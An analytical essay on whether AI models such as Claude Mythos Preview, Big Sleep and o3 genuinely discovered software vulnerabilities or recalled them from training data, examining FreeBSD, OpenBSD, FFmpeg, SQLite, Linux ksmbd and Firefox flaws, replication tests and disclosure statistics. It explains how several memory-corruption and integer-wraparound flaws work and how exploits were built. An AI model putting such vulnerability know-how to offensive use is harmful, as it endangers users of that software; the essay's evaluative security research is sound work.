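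Anthropic and FreeBSD don't seem to have responded publicly to the point about Kerberos. Carlini wrote to flyingpenguin twice in April, but according to the blog's summaries, his emails were about which model had found the flaw and how he had run it. Anthropic published his report on 2 June without adding anything about the 2007 flaw.

### Which Claude model found the flaw

There was also a dispute about whether Mythos Preview had found the flaw. FreeBSD credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and neither that credit nor Anthropic's disclosure record specifies a version of Claude. The blog had treated the credit as ambiguous between Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6, which Carlini appeared to have used for a February 2026 paper reporting more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

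On 21 April, flyingpenguin reported that Carlini had written to confirm that he used Mythos Preview, which had been available inside Anthropic since 24 February. The blog accepted this and concluded that the flaw was not among those in the February paper. It also suggested that the credit was vague because Anthropic hadn't yet announced the new model when FreeBSD published its advisory. The confirmation is one employee's word, but it comes through a critic with no obvious reason to invent it.

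The answer matters little for recall, since MIT's advisory is older than every Claude model. It would matter only if an earlier model had found the flaw in FreeBSD and Anthropic had then trained Mythos Preview on that finding.

In his second email, as flyingpenguin describes it, Carlini said he had built a harness for finding flaws in Linux, switched its target to FreeBSD and started it. The model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He then started the model in a second harness, designed for writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues give the impression of a single run, so the email slightly corrects their account of how much the model did without help. But choosing the target and starting each stage gave the model no information about where the flaw was.

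Some of the confusion comes from the work of Calif.io, a security research company that used Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits for the same flaw. According to the blog flyingpenguin, this took about four hours, and the company published the result on 29 March, three days after FreeBSD's advisory. The blog also criticizes Anthropic's post for not mentioning Calif.io's work.

The complaint is wrong, at least about the current version of the post. Carlini and colleagues say there that an independent firm, which they don't name, had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with human guidance. Anthropic edited the post on 9 April, but the edit note lists only a change to the authors' names, so the passage was presumably there from the start.

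Calif.io started from a flaw that FreeBSD had already described and patched. Its work shows that an older model could help exploit this flaw after publication, but not whether that model could have found it.

### The exploit

Even if Mythos Preview had remembered the Kerberos flaw, it would have needed a new exploit. The proof of concept that MIT received in 2007 didn't appear to run an attacker's code, and MIT believed it wasn't circulating publicly. Any Kerberos exploit published later would have attacked an ordinary program, so it would have been of little use against FreeBSD's kernel.

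Whether the FreeBSD flaw could be exploited depended on details of FreeBSD's kernel that are not in MIT's advisory. Compilers often place a guard value next to a buffer so that a program can detect an overflow and stop. FreeBSD's compiler setting added guards only to functions with buffers of characters, and this buffer was declared as an array of integers, so its function had no guard. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at a predictable address, which made the attack easier. Carlini and colleagues admit that from the source code alone they might have assumed a guard would stop the attack, but the attempt to exploit the flaw showed otherwise.

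The model used return-oriented programming, a standard technique that strings together pieces of code already present in the target. The chain was too long for the space available, so the model split the attack across several messages. The model therefore seems to have written a new program with a textbook technique, and it had to solve at least one problem specific to this target.

Carlini told flyingpenguin that the point of the FreeBSD example was the exploit, not the discovery of the flaw. Cheng and colleagues likewise write that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But Carlini and colleagues claimed in April that the model had both identified and exploited the flaw, so critics were entitled to question the claim of discovery too.

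The model probably didn't copy Calif.io's exploits, because according to Anthropic's timeline, Carlini sent his report to FreeBSD on 19 March, ten days before Calif.io published. In the report he says he attached working exploits. The cryptographic fingerprint in Anthropic's record doesn't help confirm this. Anthropic dates it to 20 March, but the document it covers includes a creation date of 14 May, so the fingerprint can't be that old. The FreeBSD developers who received the email could confirm what was attached. Anthropic hasn't published the exploit files with the record, so outsiders can't compare them with Calif.io's.

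Later models can't be tested on this flaw under the same conditions. NIST's entry for it in the National Vulnerability Database links to Calif.io's exploit, so training data collected from the web since then may include both the flaw and a working attack.

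## Previously unreported flaws in SQLite, Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg

The FreeBSD flaw looked new until people compared it with a 2007 flaw in another program. Other well-known claims of discovery concern SQLite, the Linux kernel, OpenBSD and FFmpeg. To judge these claims, we need to know what the testers gave the model and whether an earlier record could have led the model to the flaw.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

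Google's Project Zero and DeepMind built Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it in early October, the day they received the report. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

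The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded those that were trivial or affected only documentation. They gave the agent a change and the programmer's note as a starting point, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain. They chose this method, called variant analysis, because attackers keep exploiting flaws similar to ones already patched, and because an earlier flaw gives a model a definite theory to test.

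The changes weren't necessarily security fixes, however, since the researchers don't mention selecting for those. The change that led to the discovery was large, and the agent took it to be a correction to how SQLite handles certain search conditions. Google's researchers describe the new flaw as only "loosely related" to that change. The search thus began from an earlier change, apparently a correction, but not from a description of this flaw.

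SQLite refers to the columns of a table by number and uses −1 as a special value for a row's own identifier. One function in a feature that generates sequences of numbers didn't allow for −1. It used the column number to calculate a position in a short list, so −1 made it write to memory just before the start of the list.

The agent found this error partly by accident. It was trying to trigger a different, vaguely described problem, using the test that came with the change. That test needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite, so the agent used the sequence feature instead, and the program crashed there. The crash came from an assertion, a check that stops test versions of a program if something supposedly impossible happens. A SQLite programmer had therefore already written down the condition that the code relied on, although the released program leaves the check out. After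 the crash, the agent explained the cause correctly.

Google published extracts from the agent's log, whereas Anthropic hasn't released similar evidence for FreeBSD. The agent started with the wrong problem and stumbled on the right one, which would be unlikely if the model were reproducing a stored report. The dates are even better evidence. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, and an older version of the same function didn't contain the error, so there was very little time for anyone to publish a report that the model could have learned.

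The agent did rely on memory of SQLite itself, which is ordinary expertise. It often went straight to the sequence feature without looking up what was available, and the researchers remarked that it seemed to know more about SQLite than they did.

The flaw may not have been very hard to find. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had missed it because its setup left out the sequence feature. The researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 CPU hours without finding the flaw, but they still thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably do at least as well as their agent.

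Big Sleep later found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which affected every version before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). This flaw was in released versions, so the argument from unreleased code doesn't apply.

### Heelan's search of the Linux kernel

In 2025, a test on a known flaw uncovered a previously unreported one. The security researcher Sean Heelan describes the test in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. He had found a use-after-free error by hand in the login code of ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too.

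Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, including everything needed to understand the flaw, and a short explanation of what ksmbd does and who might attack it. He told the model to look for use-after-free errors and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code or search the web.

In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw eight times. Heelan counts 66 runs in which it reported no flaw and 28 false reports, so about 78% of its reports were false. The three counts add up to 102, so one may be slightly off, or some runs may have produced more than one report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three runs out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

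Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and ran the model another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But one of the other reports described a use-after-free error that was new to Heelan, in the code that logs a user out. Two network connections can share one login session. If one logs out, the kernel frees the user's record while the other may still be using it.

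He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which fits two correct reports in 100 runs. The correct report seems unlikely to have been a lucky guess, because it described the order of events and how the logout code waits only for requests on its own connection, and a guess would rarely get all of this right. The false alarms matter more for how much work it takes to use o3, because an expert had to read the reports and recognise the good one.

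Heelan told o3 what type of flaw to look for and gave it the affected code, but didn't describe either flaw. He had found the first one himself, so o3 had probably not trained on an account of it, although he doesn't give the dates that would settle this. Such an account would have been a strong clue to the second flaw, since both errors free the same record too early.

The fix Heelan proposed for the first flaw is further evidence against recall. He suggested clearing the pointer, which stores the record's location, after freeing the record. The logout code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some made the same mistake, while others explained why his fix wasn't enough. A model repeating his account would be unlikely to correct it. However, he had already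 used shared sessions to reach an earlier flaw in ksmbd. If anyone had written about that, the idea may have been in o3's training data, though not this use of it.

### A number that is both too early and too late in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw needed two errors to occur together. The model had the same setup as for FreeBSD.

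Computers that communicate over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so that the sender needs to repeat only the missing bytes. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. With each new report, it deletes any gaps that have been filled and adds any new gap to the end of the list.

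As Carlini and colleagues explain, OpenBSD checked the end of a reported range but not the start. This was usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. The other error occurred when a single range deleted the only gap in the list and also added a new one. OpenBSD then tried to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed.

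That combination seemed impossible because the range would have to start no later than the existing gap does, but after the highest byte confirmed so far. The gap starts before that byte, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions.

TCP's numbers, however, have 32 bits, so they wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which works only if they are less than half the full cycle apart. On a 12-hour clock, suppose the gap starts at 1 and the highest confirmed byte is at 3. Going the shorter way round, 8 is five hours after 3 and five hours before 1, so it counts as both later than 3 and earlier than 1. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose a number that far away and crash the machine remotely.

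Carlini and colleagues found this flaw in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but they rightly warn against quoting that figure alone, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### A counter that reaches a reserved number in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library that many services use to read and write video. In the H.264 video format, each picture consists of one or more sections called slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block belongs to, so that it smooths a block's edges using only neighbours from the same slice.

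The table stores slice numbers in 16 bits, so the highest value it can hold is 65,535. FFmpeg uses that value to mark positions that don't belong to any slice yet. But the slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't limit how high it can go. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, so the counter never gets near 65,535. In a specially made picture with 65,536 slices, the last slice gets the number 65,535, because counting starts at zero. FFmpeg then treats an empty position outside the picture as a neighbour in the same slice and writes beyond its allocated memory.

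The clash with the reserved value dates from 2003, but it became a security flaw only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, so Carlini and colleagues call the flaw 16 years old. They think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws, three of which FFmpeg had fixed by April 2026.

### Why these flaws are harder to explain by recall

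An account of a flaw in one program helps find flaws in another only to the extent that the programs are alike. MIT's Kerberos advisory applied almost exactly to FreeBSD. A model would learn from an advisory about number wraparound in another network program that numbers can wrap around, but it would still have to notice that OpenBSD doesn't check the start of a range, find the case in which OpenBSD deletes a gap and adds one at the same time, and see that a wrapped number can satisfy both conditions.

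The model is unlikely to have recalled the flaw from a report about OpenBSD itself, because a public explanation of how to crash any OpenBSD machine over the network would probably have led the developers to fix it, and they hadn't in 27 years. It is more plausible that another system shared OpenBSD's code and received a fix that OpenBSD missed, and that the model recalled that fix.

Recall matters no less for subtle flaws because, as with FreeBSD, success is stronger evidence of recall when the flaw is hard to find without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a 1% chance of recalling a usable account of the OpenBSD flaw. If it recalls one, it always finds the flaw, and if it doesn't, it finds the flaw in 5% of searches. After a success, the chance that the model recalled an account rises from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%.

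The case against recall therefore depends heavily on the flaws having no earlier record. In their account of the two flaws, Carlini and colleagues don't mention looking for one. They rely on their general argument that a zero-day must be a genuine discovery, an argument the Kerberos advisory had already weakened. A proper search would cover each project's change history and bug reports, and the same code in related operating systems and copies of FFmpeg. Until somebody does this, discovery is the more likely explanation for both flaws, because each depends so closely on how one program works.

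### Mozilla and the 271 Firefox flaws

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, according to a Mozilla statement reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla develops the browser, so the confirmation comes from people who know the code and had to repair it. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

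Mozilla's engineers ran the search themselves. They built a harness on top of their existing fuzzing system and assigned each agent a file, chosen using both human judgement and automatic signals. They told the agent, in essence, that the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. They then compared the results with known issues. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

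The comparison with known issues is especially useful because Mozilla keeps detailed reports private for months after a fix, so it can check records that outsiders can't see. This check makes it less likely that many of the 271 flaws were reworded versions of old Firefox reports. But Mozilla doesn't mention comparing them with published flaws in Chrome or Safari, so a flaw adapted from another browser could have passed as new, as the FreeBSD flaw did.

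Not all 271 flaws would let an attacker take over a computer on their own. Mozilla rates flaws by symptoms, such as an invalid use of memory, and doesn't usually build exploits to see what an attacker could do. Many of the published examples also require the attacker to have already taken over the restricted process, or sandbox, that displays web pages.

The models did try some ideas that people had used before. In recent years, researchers had reported several escapes from Firefox's sandbox that relied on altering objects shared by other parts of the program. Mozilla responded by changing the browser's design to block the whole approach. When its engineers read the agents' logs, they saw many attempts at the same kind of escape that had failed because of this change. The models may have learned the approach from published work or reached it independently.

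### From 23,019 findings to 126 CVEs

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May 2026 it reported 23,019 findings. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, could connect only 126 published CVEs to those findings in the first half of the year. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

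Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has reviewed it. Someone then has to reproduce the problem, report it and wait for the maintainers to write a fix. A CVE number may come later or not at all. The dashboard totals show how much smaller the number becomes at each stage; some of them come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

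| Date in 2026 | Findings | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed that 94% were real, according to Anthropic (2026). The rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that seem serious. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this outside check.

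CVE counts can understate the number of flaws found. Mozilla, for example, used three CVE numbers for 316 bugs in Firefox 150, some of which were found by other methods. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, or publish one on GitHub without a CVE. By November, Anthropic had counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some overlap.

Anthropic's figures may also be too favourable. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that expert contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Garrity later found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. The developer of curl, a program for transferring data, confirmed one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported.

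Garrity also questions the true-positive rate because Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weak, since maintainers may take months to fix a real flaw and a finding may have been withdrawn for several reasons. He found a more serious problem in the number of fixed findings, which was 202 on the list while the dashboard listed 421.

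All of this is evidence about how many findings are real, how serious they are and how quickly people can deal with them, but not about whether a model recalled them. A CVE record identifies a flaw but doesn't show how the finder arrived at it. The FreeBSD flaw has a CVE number and a patch, yet recall is a more plausible explanation for it than for most of the others. A finding that nobody has reviewed could still be a genuine discovery.

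The true-positive rate doesn't measure novelty either, because Anthropic counts real bugs that it later learns someone else had already reported. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. The patches may have existed before the model found the flaws, or other people may have found the flaws after the model did, while its reports were waiting for review. In the second case, the model can't have copied the patches.

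### What a hash commitment proves

The cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic publishes for unpatched flaws are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can practically recover the file from the string or construct a different file that produces the same one. Anthropic publishes the string first and the file later, so anyone can check that they match.

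In March, the researcher who found the missing check in Larder, the invented file server, could have published the hash of her report without helping an attacker. After the fix, she could have published the report, and readers could have confirmed that she wrote it before the patch came out. The hash would also match if she had copied the flaw from Pantry's 2018 fix, or if the report were wrong. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a published hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that their files "could be empty".

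A commitment can therefore rule out copying from anything published after it. For the 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched, a hash published before the patch would show that Anthropic's report was written before the patch came out. It can't rule out an earlier record of the flaw or show whether a model or a person wrote the report.

Outsiders also need to be able to confirm the date. Carlini and colleagues put hashes in their public post of 7 April, so anyone who saved the page that day has independent evidence of the date. The commitment dates in Anthropic's later list, which had 7,349 entries by November, are less reliable. Anthropic warns that they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published a hash. Garrity noted in September that Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, so the dates are a poor guide to what the public could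 see at the time.

### Are most discoveries variants?

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and don't claim that it invented new kinds of flaw. They point out that most people who find flaws also work with known types. Anthropic's dashboard supports this description. Of the roughly 95 CVEs it lists with details, almost half involve writing outside reserved memory, about one in six is a use-after-free error, and only one is labelled "other". But flaws with the same label can differ greatly. FreeBSD's missing length check and FFmpeg's clash of numbers both lead to writes outside reserved memory, though finding them takes quite different reasoning.

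More specific patterns also recur. The SQLite and FFmpeg flaws both involve −1 as a special value, since FFmpeg's table stores −1 and 65,535 as the same 16 bits. One of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla published involved a web table with more than 65,535 rows, too many for a 16-bit field. Knowing to look for small counters could have helped a model in both FFmpeg and Firefox. But a model that knew about the FFmpeg flaw would still have had to find out which field in Firefox is too small, and that one unusual table setting bypasses the limit meant to protect it.

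The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. This limits claims of superhuman insight, but a flaw that an expert could have found may still be new.

A better measure of novelty is how much work the closest earlier record would have saved. For FreeBSD, the Kerberos advisory would have saved nearly all of it. A report on Heelan's first flaw would have pointed o3 to the right object in memory, but o3 would still have had to work out how two connections could interfere. The SQLite change led the agent to the right part of the program but gave little help after that. For OpenBSD, the only earlier knowledge that clearly helps is the general fact that integers can wrap around.

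None of these four flaws belongs to a new type, so they don't show that a model can find one that does. But this is very weak evidence of a limit on what models can discover, because at the rate Stone found for 2021, two novel zero-days in 58, a set of four flaws would include a novel one only about 13% of the time.

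## When other models and other people find the same flaw

Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, other companies tested cheaper models on the best-known flaws it had found. In one test, all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. That could mean the flaw was easy to find, or that every model had learned about it from the same source.

Suppose three models all report the missing length check in Larder, the invented file server. Each may have worked it out from the code, or all three may have trained on the April advisory, in which case their reports are not independent. The tester may also have shown them only the ten lines that contain the error, which leaves little else to report.

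### The FreeBSD function on its own

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, ran the test with eight models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes what they received. He took the one function with the missing length check out of FreeBSD, told the models that it handles login data from the network and that the sender's packet sets the length, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight reported the overflow. (AISLE's summary calls them open-weights models, meaning that anyone can download them, but at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, isn't.)

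One of the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, also calculated that an attacker could write up to 304 bytes too many. That figure depends on a 400-byte limit that FreeBSD sets in another file, and the limit isn't in Fort's summary of the prompt. Either the full prompt included it, or the model had already learned that 400 bytes is the standard maximum in this network protocol, which would be ordinary expertise.

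At least six of the eight models came out in 2025, months before FreeBSD's advisory, and none could search the web. They can't have learned about FreeBSD's flaw directly, but all of them may have trained on the 2007 advisory about the same error in Kerberos.

Two days after publishing, Fort added a harder test that used both the faulty and the repaired function, because a reader had noticed that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired one. The models found the error in every run on the faulty version, but they called the repaired version safe in only 6 of 19 runs, three of them by GPT-OSS-120b. The most common false alarm was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

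Most of the models would therefore have said "vulnerable" whether or not the check was there. A model that remembered only that this function has a history of flaws would behave this way, but so would a model that took the question as a hint that something was wrong. Fort thinks his prompt probably did push the models towards finding flaws.

He also gave the same eight models the OpenBSD function, with hints such as a suggestion to consider number wraparound. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had diagnosed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". This fits the view that the FreeBSD flaw, unlike the OpenBSD one, is easy to see once someone is looking at the relevant code.

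### Whole files

Ten days later, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) described a test of whether models could find the vulnerability without being pointed to the function. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave five models the whole file and ran each one eight times. It then repeated the test with only the function.

| Model | Whole file: right function as main finding | Whole file: right function, but not as main finding | Function alone: at least part of the cause |
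|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

These FreeBSD results come from Semgrep's run-by-run tables, which Semgrep's text contradicts in places. The text reports no successes for DeepSeek on the single function. It also credits Gemini with identifying the nature of the bug, but Gemini's score means that it named the right function without explaining the error. Because Gemini was given only that function, naming it isn't evidence that Gemini found the bug.

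When given the whole file, the models named the faulty function in 10 of 40 runs, and only twice as the main finding. All five were probably trained on the Kerberos advisory, so training on it evidently doesn't make a model find the similar flaw in FreeBSD. This is modest evidence against the claim that Mythos Preview's discovery was "just retrieval", though Mythos Preview is a stronger model and may retain more of its training data.

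On OpenBSD, no whole-file run gave a completely correct answer. When given only the function, the models usually identified the missing check but overlooked the wraparound. Only four of 40 runs mentioned all three parts of the flaw, and one of those four then called the code safe.

Semgrep's whole-file test follows Anthropic's method less closely than Semgrep says. Carlini and colleagues also started each agent on one file, but their agents could run the program and test their ideas, and they found the OpenBSD flaw in a series of about 1,000 runs. Eight attempts with a plain prompt can easily miss a flaw that a longer search would find. Vidoc, another security company, got a different result on OpenBSD. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

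The choice of function matters so much because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is faulty. A model that always catches the faulty one but also flags 30% of the sound ones will produce about 3,000 false reports along with the right one. Fort answers that a good surrounding system narrows the search and filters the reports, as AISLE's and Anthropic's do. That seems right, but it means his test left out the part of the job he considers most valuable.

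### A replication by the programmer who added the flaw

Niels Provos added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. In 2026 he tried to find the flaw again with an early version of IronCurtain, his open-source system for running agents, and described the result on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but didn't test it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it wrote a program that tried many inputs on a single function. Within seconds the program found an input that triggered the flaw, and the model used it to crash a real copy of OpenBSD.

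Provos already knew the flaw, so he could choose the right code and tell when the model was getting close. The replication shows that a commercially available model can recognise this flaw and confirm it with an expert's help, but it can't show how likely the model would have been to examine that code unprompted.

Provos's later results are better evidence of discovery. After he improved the system, it found previously unreported flaws in other open-source projects. One was an 18-year-old error in a widely used library, which GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found without manual steering. Provos used a stronger model to judge how serious the error was. Other people can't yet check whether similar flaws had already been published, because Provos is withholding the details until the maintainers have dealt with the ones he reported.

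### HoF-Bench and the recovery of 95 known flaws

AISLE later repeated its experiment on a larger scale in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). The company collected 95 published CVEs that its own system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL, curl and the medical-records program OpenEMR. It then ran ten inexpensive models on the unpatched code, with four passes per model. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, recovered 65 of the 95 (68%).

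The models received the names and contents of one to seven files, including the faulty one, but not the CVE number, description or fix. The files had a median total of 911 lines. A larger model then judged the reports without being told which model had written each one. A report counted only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE.

Simecek and colleagues say they can't exclude contamination, because the CVEs are public, but the dates nearly rule it out for some of the models. Fort says AISLE has run its system on live software since mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120b in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of June 2024, so its training data should contain none of these reports. It still recovered 52 of the 95. GPT-5.6 luna is much newer, and the 13 more it recovered could reflect greater skill, memory or both.

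A system built on language models had already found all 95 flaws in the test, so the test leaves out whatever such systems tend to miss. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show that cheap models would find 68% of all flaws in these projects. Every set of files in the test also includes a known flaw, and the score counts only the flaws recovered, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Simecek and colleagues counted three or four distinct reports from the models for each flaw recovered, but nobody checked whether the unmatched reports were wrong.

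Recovering known flaws can show that a model recognises an error when it sees the right code, and which errors are hard. The best model for JavaScript recovered every JavaScript flaw in the set, while the typical model recovered only 31% of the flaws in C, the language of OpenSSL and most operating systems. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found when given a briefing on the code were in C. The models did badly on OpenSSL and curl, two of the most written-about programs in the set, which would be odd if they mostly recalled published CVEs.

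### Echo's study and the test for shared memory

Echo, a security company, let three models search freely, whereas the tests described so far asked whether models could find a flaw that someone had already chosen. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one model.

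This seems to count against recall. The three models trained on much of the same public text, so if they were mostly recalling published flaws, we would expect them to report many of the same ones.

Some arithmetic shows how much overlap to expect without shared memory. The totals imply that each model reported about 48 issues on average and that each pair of models shared about 7.7. If the models had searched independently in a pool of N equally visible issues, two lists of 48 would share about 48² / N, so a shared 7.7 suggests a pool of about 300. Each issue would then have a 16% chance of appearing on any one list, and the number on all three would be about

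300 × 0.16³ ≈ 1.2

Echo found one. The overlap is about what we would expect if the models had searched independently, and there is no sign of a group of famous flaws that every model knew. The calculation is rough because the models reported different numbers of issues and some issues must be easier to see than others.

Low overlap doesn't rule out recall, however. Developers normally fix published flaws, so the current version of a popular project should contain few that a model could recall. One model may also recall an obscure report, perhaps about another program, that the others don't.

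Repeated searches by one model might differ almost as much as searches by different models. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found over four passes. Echo would have to compare the disagreement between models with the disagreement between repeated searches by one model to show how much comes from differences between the models, but Mitchell reports no such comparison.

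The biggest weakness is that many of the 121 issues remain unconfirmed. Echo sent the 55 that the models rated high or critical to automatic testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. Mitchell doesn't say how many of those 31 were found by more than one model. The overlap among them could be anywhere from zero to 68%, depending on how many of the 21 shared issues they include. False alarms probably lower the measured overlap, because a model can wrongly report many more flaws than a program really has, so two models are less likely to agree on a false one.

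Two companies can also find entirely different confirmed flaws in the same software. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort lists FreeBSD's advisories from April 2026. AISLE found three of the flaws, and Anthropic found two, plus the one from March. All six are different. But an advisory usually credits whoever reported the flaw first, so a company that finds the same flaw later may leave no public trace. Fort says Anthropic did not find AISLE's three, but he can't know that from a list of credits.

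### Duplicate reports to maintainers

Maintainers see duplicate reports that public credits don't show. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a spring 2026 thread on the oss-security mailing list, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said the kernel was getting duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) gave the only rate, saying that the file-sharing program Samba gets more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

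Bagnall added that each invalid report seemed invalid in its own way. If this is typical, it helps reconcile Samba's duplicates with Echo's low overlap, because Echo's 121 issues may include many errors that only one model would make.

The Decoder reports a more extreme case. Himanshu Anand, the analyst who built an exploit from the React patches, told an online shop that its site let people complete purchases without paying. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks. This is only one case, and The Decoder doesn't report how many of the other ten used a language model.

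Duplicate reports made during an embargo can't come from a published report of the flaw, though the finders' models may still share something else, such as knowledge of the same earlier flaws. Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public, since someone with worse intentions may have asked the model the same question. Another participant in the thread was sceptical, having sent about a dozen reports to one project without hearing of any duplicates. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer invalid AI-generated reports, so hearing nothing is weak evidence that there were no duplicates.

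### Dirty Frag

Someone else who has an exploit for a flaw did not necessarily find the flaw independently. In late April 2026, the security company Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with the help of AI. At about the same time, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a related pair of flaws called Dirty Frag. On 7 May he agreed with Linux distributors to keep the details private for five days, but within hours someone else had published an exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* quotes Kim as saying that "an unrelated third party independently published the exploit", while The Decoder described the third parties as having independently discovered the same class of flaw.

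In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message sent that evening, SiCk (2026) gives a different account of at least one exploit. He writes that he built his from the fix, which was already in a public copy of the kernel's code. Another researcher had publicly pointed out that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. SiCk says he had no contact with anyone involved in the embargo and hadn't known about it. James (2026) replied the next day, thanking him for correcting the record and saying the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. By SiCk's account, the exploit was an N-day and not a rediscovery. He also doesn't mention using a language model, so the case provides little evidence about what models can do.

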